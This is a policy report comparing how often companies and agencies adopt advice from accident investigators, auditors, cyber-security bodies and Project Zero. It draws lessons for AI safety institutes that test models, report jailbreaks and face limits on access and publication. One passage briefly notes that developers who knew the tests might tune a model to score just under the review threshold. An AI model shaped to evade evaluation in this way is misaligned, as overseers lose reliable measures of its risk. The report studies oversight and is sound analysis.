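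Each body treats partial adoption differently. GAO counts a recommendation as not implemented if an agency carries out most but not all of it, whereas the CSB may accept an alternative. Daval and colleagues counted any approval after a favourable vote as a match, but couldn't systematically check whether the FDA had approved the drug for the same patients the committee had in mind. GAO's 77 per cent may therefore represent more real change than the FDA's 88 per cent.

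Some recommendations are also much easier to follow than others. After an anchor damaged an oil pipeline off California in 2021, the NTSB asked the federal pipeline regulator to publish a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt safety management systems. The regulator published the bulletin, which didn't require anyone to install anything, in March 2025, and the NTSB lists this among its successes. A recommendation that every railway fit new equipment would count the same in an uptake rate, although it might take ten years and cost billions of dollars.

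GAO's record with the US Treasury suggests that important advice can take longer. In June 2024 GAO had 34 open priority recommendations to the Treasury. The Treasury implemented four of them (12 per cent) over roughly the next year, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025). This rate isn't fairly comparable with the 77 per cent, because the Treasury had only about a year and the list contained only advice it had not already taken.

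Some recommendations are adopted so late that an earlier count would record them as failures. In 2016 GAO reported that student loan borrowers, especially those on the West Coast, had trouble reaching call centres. It recommended minimum opening hours, which the Education Department adopted in October 2024. Under GAO's five-year rule, that recommendation would have counted as a failure. The CSB has waited even longer for some results. After a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery, it made a recommendation to California's governor and legislature, which it closed as satisfactorily addressed in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2026).

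The FDA's measured agreement with its advisory committees rises over time for positive votes and falls for negative ones. One year after the votes, the agency had approved 85 per cent of the new drugs that committees supported and withheld approval from 88 per cent of those they opposed. By November 2022, the figures were 97 and 67 per cent because the FDA had approved more drugs from both groups, sometimes after new evidence appeared. A drug that the agency approved five years after a negative vote counts as a disagreement, even if the committee would have supported it by then.

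Advisers can also raise their adoption rate by recommending what they expect the recipient to accept. GAO has a published target of 80 per cent, which gives its staff a reason to avoid recommendations that agencies are likely to reject. This may make the advice more practical, but a body that recommends only what an agency already planned to do could reach 100 per cent without influencing anything. The NTSB guards against one version of this by giving a separate status to recommendations that the recipient was already following.

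Recipients can also affect the adoption rate by choosing when to ask for advice. Advisory committees reviewed 55 per cent of the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2010 but only 6 per cent in 2021. Daval and colleagues suggest that the agency may have become more selective about when to call a meeting. If officials avoid asking when they expect an unwelcome answer, agreement will stay high while the committees lose influence. GAO and the NTSB can make recommendations without being asked by the recipient.

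These differences matter for the only comparable figure on AI, the 14 per cent that Stephen Casper and colleagues found. It is far lower than the rates in the table, but it counts only responses that companies publicly attributed to a finding. None of the other six bodies relies on recipients to volunteer such a statement. In 2025 the NTSB's recommendations staff reviewed 132 responses and sent or made 138 follow-up emails and calls. If they had only searched for public announcements that credited the NTSB, they would probably have found far fewer successes.

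### Adopted after half a century: automatic braking for trains

On 20 August 1969, two commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The NTSB, then two years old, began pressing for equipment that would automatically stop a train if its driver made a mistake. The modern version, positive train control, tracks a train's position and speed and applies the brakes if the driver is about to pass a stop signal or is going too fast.

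The Federal Railroad Administration supported research into such systems but declined to make railways install them. It told Congress in 1994 and 2004 that the systems would cost far more than the accidents they prevented. The NTSB, which had included the equipment in its first list of "most wanted" safety improvements in 1990, disagreed and kept recommending it.

On 12 September 2008 the driver of a commuter train in Los Angeles, who had been sending text messages, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. About a month later, a new federal law required positive train control on most main lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous chemicals. The original deadline was the end of 2015, but Congress extended it, and railways finished the work in December 2020.

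By then the NTSB had investigated more than 150 accidents that the equipment could have prevented, in which more than 300 people had died. Some died after Congress passed the law, including eight people killed in May 2015 when a passenger train took a curve in Philadelphia at about twice the speed limit, on track where the equipment was not yet working.

Judged by its uptake in 1980 or 2000, this recommendation would have looked like a failure. The NTSB never persuaded the regulator that the benefits justified the expense, and Congress compelled the railways to act only after a disaster. But because the NTSB had spent decades describing the remedy, legislators could adopt it within weeks, when they might otherwise have ordered another study.

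### Never adopted: a national rule on combustible dust

Fine particles of sugar, flour, plastic or metal can explode if they ignite while hanging in the air. After three fatal dust explosions in 2003, the CSB looked for others and found 281 fires and explosions between 1980 and 2005, which had killed 119 people. In November 2006 it recommended that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, write a general standard on combustible dust for American industry.

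OSHA increased inspections under its existing rules instead of writing a new standard. On 7 February 2008, dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Georgia and killed 14 workers. A new standard could hardly have taken effect in the 15 months between the recommendation and the explosion. But the explosion increased the pressure on OSHA, which announced in 2009 that it would start work on one.

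OSHA never finished the standard. In 2013 the CSB formally declared OSHA's response unacceptable. In May 2017 an explosion at a corn mill in Wisconsin killed five workers, and later that year OSHA dropped the project from its agenda. The CSB called for a standard again in its December 2023 report on the explosion, 17 years after its original recommendation, and OSHA has still not issued one.

It is hard to say how many deaths a standard would have prevented. OSHA's existing rules for grain mills, for example, didn't prevent the explosion in Wisconsin. The extra inspections may also have saved lives, in which case the CSB's advice had some effect even though OSHA refused the main request.

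Advice to individual companies could also fail. In December 2010, a metal dust explosion killed three workers at AL Solutions in West Virginia. The CSB later made four recommendations to the company and, in October 2020, closed all four as "Unacceptable Action/No Response Received", according to CSB voting records. The board could do little more because there was no general standard and it had no power to compel the company to act.

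### The closest match to an AI safety institute

Of the six bodies, the CSB most resembles an AI safety institute. It is a small team of technical specialists with a budget of about $14 million in 2024, comparable to the roughly $10 million CAISI received in 2026. It can't fine anyone or write regulations. Much of its advice goes to private companies that know their equipment better than outsiders do, and it also tries to influence regulators and the people who write industry standards.

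FDA committees resemble UK AISI more closely in one respect, because they judge a private company's product before the public can buy it. But they advise a regulator that can block the sale, while UK AISI mostly gives its findings to the company that wants to sell the product.

The CSB differs from the institutes mainly in that it acts after an explosion, when the danger is clear and relatives, insurers and journalists all want to know what the company will change. An institute that finds a jailbreak before launch can usually describe only what somebody might do with it, and the company can reasonably dispute how likely that is. This should make an institute's advice easier to reject than the CSB's, especially if following it would delay a launch.

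On the other hand, repairs are easier before release. A developer can retrain a filter in days, while a refinery may have to shut down to replace its pipes. The 2025 repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly of this kind, so a high uptake rate for such findings would not be surprising.

The CSB also has a legal right to enter a site and demand documents. It publishes its recommendations, and anyone can look up whether the recipient has acted. AI safety institutes rely on companies for access and report most flaws privately. The NTSB also does some of its work outside its published recommendations. In 2025 it recorded 356 "safety actions", many of them changes that companies and agencies made during an investigation after talking to its staff. After a light rail vehicle overran the end of the line in Norristown, Pennsylvania, that May, the local transit authority worked with investigators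 and cut the approach speed from 15 to 5 miles per hour. Changes like this don't need a formal recommendation, so the NTSB's 90 per cent adoption rate doesn't count them. An uptake rate based only on an institute's published advice would likewise miss changes that companies made after private advice.

These rates are hard to apply to AI safety institutes, mainly because AI developers replace their models so quickly. NTSB recommendations usually take several years to close, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, and GAO waits five years before counting how many of its own were adopted. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 and had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra by November. A fix that took five years would arrive long after customers had stopped using the model that needed it. A more useful rate for an AI safety institute would count the recommendations a developer had adopted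 by the day it released a model, and again when it released the next one.

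## Which institutional features raise uptake

Adoption rates for advice from accident investigators, auditors and other advisers differ for too many reasons to show why recipients follow it. It is more useful to compare similar advice with and without one feature, such as a legal duty or a deadline. Medical guidance in England, security orders to US government agencies and a Google team's reports of software flaws all allow rough comparisons of this kind. None of these were experiments, so other explanations remain possible in each case.

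### Legal force in the English health service

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on treatment. *Should Countries Set an Explicit Health Benefits Package?* describes NICE's main kinds of guidance. Technology appraisals assess whether a particular product, such as a new drug, works and is worth its price. Guidelines make recommendations on broader subjects, such as how to manage a disease.

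NICE produces appraisals and guidelines, but only appraisals have legal force. If NICE approves a product and a doctor considers it best for a patient, the local NHS body must provide it, according to the article *NICE*. Doctors don't have to follow either appraisals or guidelines, though NICE expects them to take both into account.

This could be a good test of the effect of legal force, since the adviser and the health service are the same in both cases, but the evidence on uptake is thin. *Trends in procedures for infertility and caesarean sections* notes that earlier research concentrated on appraisals, and that numerous evaluations found the NHS had not fully implemented NICE's guidance. A duty to fund a treatment evidently doesn't guarantee that patients receive it. *Evidence into practice*, a study of breast cancer drugs, reports that information is limited on whether eligible patients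 get the drugs NICE has recommended.

Even good figures for appraisals and guidelines would be hard to compare. An appraisal concerns one product, and a hospital can easily check whether it offers it, whereas following a guideline may require many people to change how they work. Drug companies also have a strong reason to tell doctors about a product NICE has approved, while a guideline may have no one promoting it. Full uptake also isn't the aim, because a doctor may be right not to prescribe an approved drug to a particular patient.

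The duty also makes the NHS pay for treatments but doesn't make anyone stop using a poor one. Only two of 45 reports on the uptake of NICE's guidance examined advice to stop doing something, according to *Trends in procedures for infertility and caesarean sections*. In one case use declined, as NICE had advised, but in the other doctors prescribed more of the drug. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but asking a developer to postpone a launch is more like advising someone to give something up than advising them to buy a new drug.

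Some doctors do not want guidelines to become compulsory. The main objection set out in *Mandatory implementation of NICE Guidelines for the care of bipolar disorder* is that compulsory guidelines could lead to wasteful or harmful care if they went further than the evidence. Critics said NICE's guideline on psychosis and schizophrenia did go further, because it recommended one kind of therapy more strongly than before although NICE had not updated its review of the research since 2009. Legal force increases the uptake of bad advice as well as good, and advice about AI models goes out of date much faster than advice about therapy.

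### Orders to fix known flaws

American cyber defence offers a clearer comparison. In November 2021 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI) began publishing a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers are already using. CISA lists a flaw only if it has good evidence of attacks and a remedy is available. Each entry has a deadline for applying the remedy, most often three weeks. A binding order that CISA issued with the catalogue requires civilian federal agencies to meet these deadlines, but everyone else is free to ignore them.

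In *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, a report for the security company Bitsight, Edwards (2024) measured the difference using internet scans for vulnerable devices at more than a million organisations. The scans could detect only about a fifth of the flaws in the catalogue. Edwards used the dates when scans first and last found each flaw at an organisation to estimate how many flaws disappeared before the deadline.

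Federal agencies fixed 63 per cent more of the flaws on time than other organisations did, an average gap of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, the agencies fixed 53.6 per cent on time and the others 34.2 per cent. The binding order seems to have helped, but the agencies still missed the deadline for nearly half of these critical flaws.

CISA's figures also suggest that legal force raises uptake. In *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley reported that the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72 per cent at federal agencies, which had to obey the order. It fell by 31 per cent among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scanning service but did not have to obey. CISA checked the systems of both groups, so monitoring alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But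 CISA was judging its own programme, and it did not say how many flaws each group started with.

Some of the 15-point gap could also come from the agencies having more money and better information. Edwards found that larger organisations fix flaws faster, and many federal agencies are large. The agencies can see their unfixed flaws on a government dashboard, whereas some of the organisations in Bitsight's worldwide comparison may never have read the catalogue. Being part of government doesn't seem to be an advantage in itself, because government bodies as a whole, including state and local ones, were slow to fix flaws.

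Edwards's data also suggest that a public list may have some effect without legal force. Organisations took 174 days to fix half of their listed flaws, compared with 621 days for unlisted ones. The listed flaws were more often severe, but even among critical flaws, organisations fixed the listed ones 2.6 times as fast. CISA's list may not have caused the difference, since attackers were using the listed flaws and organisations had good reason to fix them quickly anyway.

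### What binding orders could not do

In May 2015 an earlier order from the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, gave civilian agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws in systems connected to the internet. They had previously had no deadline. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) reports that agencies fixed 58 per cent of these flaws on time in the first year and 87 per cent in the second. Chris Krebs, then head of CISA, credited the order with cutting the average time to fix a critical flaw from 149 days to 20, according to FedScoop's *Why patch management now takes agencies 20 days instead of 149*. But neither set of figures includes organisations outside the order, which may have become faster too.

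In the fourth year, the share of flaws fixed on time fell to 61 per cent. Officials blamed a 35-day government shutdown, which had sent home many of the people who fix them. The legal duty had not changed, so if the officials are right, a staff shortage undid most of the improvement.

Difficult repairs also took much longer than the law allowed. In September 2016 the department gave agencies 45 days to deal with flaws in firewalls and other network equipment. After six months they had dealt with about half of the affected devices, and they only reported finishing in October 2018, about two years late. Officials explained that agencies had to replace a lot of old equipment, some of it essential to their work. An institute that asked a developer to rebuild its safeguards might face a similar delay even if it had legal authority to require the work.

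SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the order behind CISA's catalogue had no penalty for agencies that missed a deadline. The order may have worked without one because the agencies belong to the same government as CISA and their managers answer to the White House and Congress. AI companies are in a different position, so the size of the effect on agencies is a poor guide to how a similar order would affect OpenAI or Anthropic.

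CISA (2026) replaced the catalogue's rules on 10 June with an order that ties deadlines more closely to risk. Agencies now have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and must check for signs of a break-in, but some minor flaws can wait until the next major upgrade, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. If agencies fix similar flaws faster than they did under the old rules, that would be better evidence about the effect of deadlines than Edwards's data. Organisations in his study generally fixed flaws with shorter deadlines sooner, but CISA had tended to give the shortest deadlines to flaws used in ransomware attacks, which organisations may have fixed quickly anyway.

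### Deadlines with a threat of publication

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. It can't order another company to fix anything, but it can publish what it finds. Google Project Zero (2019), a guide the team has kept up to date, sets out the policy. The team sends the company a detailed technical description of the flaw and allows 90 days for a fix. If the fix arrives in time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. If it doesn't, the team publishes them at the deadline, although it may allow another 14 days when a fix is nearly ready. According to the guide, the team had made only ten exceptions in 2,103 cases.

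By July 2025, companies had fixed 95.5 per cent of 2,131 flaws under the team's deadline policy, and the other 95 had become public without a fix. Since February 2015, the team has offered companies an extra 14 days beyond the 90-day deadline. Of the 1,927 flaws it counted from then on, companies fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the extra time.

These figures leave out reports that a company declined to act on. In those cases, the team publishes the details and its assessment of the company's response. Schoen (2022) gives a fuller count for 2019 to 2021, when the team reported 376 flaws. Companies fixed 351 of them (93 per cent) and declined to fix 14, and the other 11 were still open. The rate is very high on either count, but Schoen warns that Project Zero's reports may be unusual, because companies both trust the team and fear publication.

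For more than a decade before the deadline, Google's researchers let companies decide when to publish. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. After the deadline began, one company responded 40 per cent faster to reports about the same product over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. It is hard to tell how much the deadline contributed, because Project Zero has not given a success rate for the earlier period and companies may have been improving their security for other reasons.

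Another programme, the Zero Day Initiative, gives companies 120 days. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in finding software flaws, examined 1,417 of the initiative's advisories. For flaws with a fix, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Under Project Zero's 90-day limit, the yearly average was between 52 and 67 days from 2019 to 2021. Companies seem to take longer when the limit is longer, although the programmes deal with different flaws and one figure is a median while the other is a mean.

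A deadline doesn't affect every company the same way. In Schoen's data, Linux developers took 25 days on average and Microsoft took 83. Schoen suspects that Microsoft was slower because it normally releases security updates once a month.

Some of the benefit may also come from delaying fixes for problems that other people report. Project Zero understands that some companies have put its reports ahead of reports without deadlines. If an AI safety institute set deadlines, a developer might likewise fix the flaws the institute found first and leave a more dangerous one reported by an academic or its own staff until later. This would raise the institute's uptake rate without necessarily making the model safer.

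### Whether publicity helps by itself

Project Zero combines a deadline with a threat of publication, so the effects of the two can't be separated using its record alone. Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of publicity using American records of software flaws from 2001 to 2003. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, who shared the data, concluded that public disclosure makes companies release fixes sooner. In the raw figures, however, publicly known flaws lasted longer than flaws that only the company knew about.

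*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a reanalysis of the data, suggests that this is because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and companies fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other differences, the reanalysis concludes that fixes for privately reported flaws took about 35 per cent longer. However, a positive coefficient in this kind of statistical model normally means a faster fix, so the published numbers seem to support the opposite conclusion. The model also explained little of the variation (R² = 0.148). The reanalysis gives a useful warning about severity but does little to settle whether public disclosure leads to faster fixes.

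In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of announcing flaws earlier. Within about a week of reporting a flaw to a company, it now publicly names the company and the affected product and gives the date when the 90-day disclosure deadline expires (Willis, 2025). It keeps the technical details private at that stage.

The fix rate has not improved so far in the trial. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 46 flaws that the team reported in 2026 and whose 90-day deadline had passed by 3 November. Companies had fixed 37 in time and three more within the extra 14 days, or 87 per cent in total, compared with 97 per cent over the previous decade. Five of the six unfixed flaws were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and the other was only two days overdue. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* lists four earlier flaws that took between 148 and 201 days to fix.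 The sample is small, and a few slow teams at Google account for much of the shortfall, so the trial doesn't show that early publicity is useless.

AI safety institutes could copy Project Zero's early announcements more safely than its full disclosure. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws hardly helps attackers, because each flaw is usually only one part of an attack and takes a lot of skilled work to use. A universal jailbreak may take no such work, since an attacker could copy it. But an institute could announce that it had reported a serious jailbreak to a named developer on a certain date, and later say whether the developer had fixed it, without explaining how the jailbreak works.

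### How advice can work without force

Project Zero's record shows that companies often follow advice they could legally ignore. Political scientists and environmental researchers have tried to explain when this happens.

In *The New European Agencies: Regulation by Information* (1997), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone discussed several European Union agencies that could collect and assess information but could not make rules. He argued that they could still influence behaviour through information and persuasion. If governments, companies and the public trust an agency's information, they will use it in their own decisions, which other people will then have to take into account. The agency's influence therefore depends on its reputation. Majone thought an agency could protect its reputation more easily as part of a network of similar bodies in other countries, because its staff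 would want to keep the respect of their peers.

Joint testing by UK AISI and CAISI probably raises uptake, since a company would find it harder to dismiss a shared result as reflecting one government's politics.

Persuasion may, however, depend on legal power in the background. The European Medicines Agency, for example, only gives opinions on new drugs, but drug companies have to take them seriously because they can't sell a drug across the EU without a licence from the European Commission. Majone's mechanism also requires readers who can act on the information. CISA's catalogue has many such readers, because any network owner can look up a flaw and install the fix. But when an institute sends a finding privately to a developer, customers and investors can't respond to it.

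David Cash and colleagues concentrated on the advice itself in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003). They studied why decision-makers use some scientific advice about the environment and development but ignore other advice, and concluded that it needs three qualities:

- Credibility, which means that the people who receive the advice accept its evidence and technical arguments.
- Relevance, which Cash and colleagues call "salience". The advice has to help with a decision that the recipients actually face.
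- Legitimacy, which means that the recipients think the advisers were unbiased and treated different interests fairly.

Credibility and legitimacy can conflict. A small group of leading scientists might produce very credible advice, for instance, but the people it affects may think it illegitimate because nobody consulted them.

The advice behind the 2025 repairs was credible because engineers could run the attacks themselves, relevant because the attacks concerned current or forthcoming products, and legitimate because both companies had agreed to the tests. Anthropic considered the order restricting Fable 5 neither credible nor legitimate, and obeyed it without accepting that the flaw was serious.

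One problem with this theory is that it can easily become circular. If a company follows some advice, an observer can infer that the company found it credible, then cite that credibility to explain why the company followed it. A proper test would rate the advice's credibility before anyone knew how the company responded.

The theory also mostly leaves out how burdensome advice is to follow. UK AISI's reports on GPT-5.6 seem to have been credible, relevant and legitimate, and OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks in them but did not delay the launch. UK AISI may never have asked for a delay. But if these three qualities are enough only when advice is easy to follow, the explanation needs to include the burden of following it.

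### The features ranked by strength of evidence

This ranking reflects how good the evidence is that each feature raises uptake. A feature near the bottom may still be valuable.

1. A regulator able to act. CISA's catalogue provides the best comparison, because federal agencies had to follow the same entries that others could ignore, and they fixed more flaws on time. The evidence about private companies is weaker and comes mainly from cases of the shadow of hierarchy, in which companies change their behaviour because they expect an order.
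2. A deadline. Federal agencies became faster after the 2015 order, and companies seem to adjust to the time that Project Zero or the Zero Day Initiative allows. But there was always a legal duty or a threat of publication behind the deadline, so an institute should not expect the same from a date in a private email.
3. Publication. The evidence is suggestive. Project Zero's long record is impressive, but its early announcements have not yet produced better results. The Chief Coroner's naming of organisations that don't answer may help coroners get replies, but those organisations also have a legal duty to reply.
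4. Retesting. There is good evidence that advisers need it to know what recipients have done, but only suggestive evidence that it makes recipients do more. GAO found that officials had used scans to check compliance with two of five federal orders and had relied on agencies' own reports for the other three. They recorded the 2016 order on network equipment as complete, yet two of the 12 agencies in GAO's sample could not show that they had done the work. Project Zero has also found first attempts at a fix that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw.
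5. Specific advice. Project Zero's reports, CISA's entries and the institutes' successful bug reports all identified a particular fault. This is suggestive at best, because none of the comparisons includes equally serious faults that the adviser described only vaguely. Faults that are easy to describe precisely may also be easier to fix.
6. A duty to respond. It probably produces more replies, but there is little sign that it produces more changes. The US aviation regulator, whose parent department must answer the NTSB, had a lower uptake rate in 2025 than private companies and other outside recipients, though it may simply have received more difficult requests.
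7. Independent funding. None of these comparisons tests its effect on uptake. Google pays for Project Zero, yet the team publicly lists Google's overdue flaws, so an adviser can sometimes be candid about the organisation that funds it. Funding may have more influence on what an adviser is willing to report than on whether the recipient acts on it.

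## Can an institute criticise companies and governments on which its access depends?

The need for access, as well as funding, could make an institute cautious. An institute needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and a developer that dislikes a published result can refuse the next request.

Defenders of voluntary access think it gives institutes influence, because testers who see a model early and from the inside find more serious flaws, and engineers listen to people they have worked with for months. Critics think it weakens their criticism, because staff who hope to test the next model will be careful about what they publish about the current one.

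The most visible interference in 2026 came from the White House, although both sides of the debate usually focus on companies. The White House delayed UK AISI's access to new models, and administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

### The hold on British testing

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the White House's cybersecurity office, the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

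The only model UK AISI definitely missed is Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. De Zoete, who runs UK AISI, acknowledged the institute did not have it.

It is less clear what happened to the models released on 22 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to these launches and counted it as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. But neither company confirmed withholding these models from the British testers, and there is no confirmed case of OpenAI withholding anything.

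Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official also told Politico that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or it only required American testers to go first.

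A government has some reason to go first. A model that can find unknown flaws in software threatens everyone who runs it, and the government may want to repair its own systems before anyone else starts looking for flaws. But Britain faces the same threat, and the hold gave it less time to prepare.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. Developers could again share models with UK AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment, so the administration's reason for the change is unknown.

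Narayan, the British minister for AI, said the next day that early access would continue and that Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep it. He wanted Britain to become "one of the hardest countries in the world to attack" with AI. The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the change. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he was cautious about how long access would last, telling Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

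The Politico and Telegraph reports appeared seventeen days apart. The interruption probably lasted longer, since Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1 when Politico wrote about the request. UK AISI still had access to OpenAI's models afterwards, and tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November before its release.

Nothing in the American explanation suggests that the hold was punishment for something UK AISI had published. A more tactful institute would probably have lost access too, so this episode gives UK AISI little reason to soften its findings about companies. It may affect British ministers differently. They now know that one request from Washington can stop the tests, so they have a new reason to avoid criticising American AI policy in public, whatever their testers find.

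### CAISI's missing reports

On 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order. They included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office later asked for the hold on British testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account. CAISI would still test models and work with other agencies, but it would not publish the results.

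The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. It also described a struggle inside the administration, where some officials thought the executive order gave a new group the work CAISI already did. The instruction may therefore have been partly about who controls testing.

There is no sign that the developers asked for it. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

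An early objection came from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, who on 30 June asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued in his letter that open findings help other researchers and companies that build tests (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He added that CAISI's published work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Budd supported the NSA's role in protecting national security and wanted the two agencies to work together.

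The pause was supposed to last while agencies carried out the order. They finished the order's testing framework around the start of August, but ABC News reported in November that CAISI had still not resumed publishing its research.

Some of CAISI's work has still become public. In October the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for the chemistry risks of AI models, through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the draft guidance on measuring uplift, followed on 24 November. In July, UK AISI posted its joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

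The public can still learn how CAISI thinks people should test models, and how one Chinese model performed. But it can no longer read the centre's own account of how leading American models perform, which is the part that could embarrass a developer or contradict an official.

CAISI's staff would also take a risk by criticising the government. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that the staff report informally to a White House office. This puts them closer still to the people they might criticise.

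Some people see an advantage in this arrangement, since being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. People defend voluntary access to companies in a similar way, arguing that an adviser gives up some independence to get a better hearing. But an adviser that can publish has another way to be heard if private conversations fail, and CAISI has mostly lost that option.

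### A framework that companies can read and the public can't

The administration has also kept its rules for testing models secret. On 4 August it discussed the voluntary framework in Washington with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, but had no plans to publish the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

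The Protect Democracy Project requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, with some exemptions. Ten days later the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days, citing limited resources, according to a court declaration by Protect Democracy (2026). The nonprofit appealed the next day.

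On 1 September the group sued that office, the White House science office and the Commerce and Treasury departments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was using.

The government produced 132 pages of records in mid-September. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who received them from Protect Democracy, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government answered that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold them all.

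The government did have to describe what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the contents:

- A seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.
- A draft executive order from 24 May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority.
- Twenty-eight messages to AI developers between 25 June and 17 September, naming the "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release.

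The messages cast doubt on a White House official's denial in July that companies needed government approval for their early partners. The earliest message is from the day before OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to its first approved partners.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. The framework will stay secret until a judge rules or the government changes its mind.

### How much secrecy security requires

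The government told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also relied on exemptions for confidential business information, legal advice and discussions with the president, and on a law that protects information about cyber threats. It said the list of trusted partners came from confidential customer lists.

There are good reasons to withhold some of the records. Thieves could use a list of organisations with early access to a dangerous model to work out where to look for it. A developer that knew the exact tests might train a model to score just below the threshold for review. Developers also want to protect their unreleased products, and Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that the order calls for confidentiality and intellectual property protections for models under review. Without these protections, fewer companies might volunteer.

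The critics mostly accept this. On 9 September a coalition of 28 groups asked Trump to publish the framework, including its standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that he might need to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, so the complaint is not purely partisan.

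The letter argues that a framework shared only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. It also points out that Congress is trying to write its own rules for advanced AI and needs to know what the administration has already done. Allen adds that the administration has punished an AI company before, so the public can't simply trust it to act in good faith.

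The critics have the better argument about the framework itself. The government said it could not release any part of the seven pages, yet it had discussed a draft with a group of companies. It is hard to see why the public can't know, for example, whether a developer has to answer the testers' findings or how long a review may take, since such details would help an attacker very little.

Secrecy also makes it harder to understand what happened to UK AISI. On 13 October, the day after Narayan's announcement, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the October reversal may be an exception that officials can withdraw. If it doesn't, the September request had some other basis, and British officials can't look up what would trigger another.

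### Private reports or publication

The best evidence for confidential reporting is still the repairs made in 2025, which depended on inside access. A company would be reckless to share details of its defences with someone who might immediately publish a working attack.

Publication tells customers, legislators and journalists that something is wrong, which they must know before they can press for a change. The Associated Press compared AI testing with the work of the US road safety regulator, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. Manufacturers know that buyers can use those results to choose a safer car.

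AI safety institutes also depend more on companies for access than crash testers do. Crash testers can get a car that is already on sale without the manufacturer's goodwill. An institute can likewise test a released model, or one that anyone can download, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. But without the developer's cooperation, it would lose access to early versions and internal information, and with them the chance to find a flaw before the public is exposed to it.

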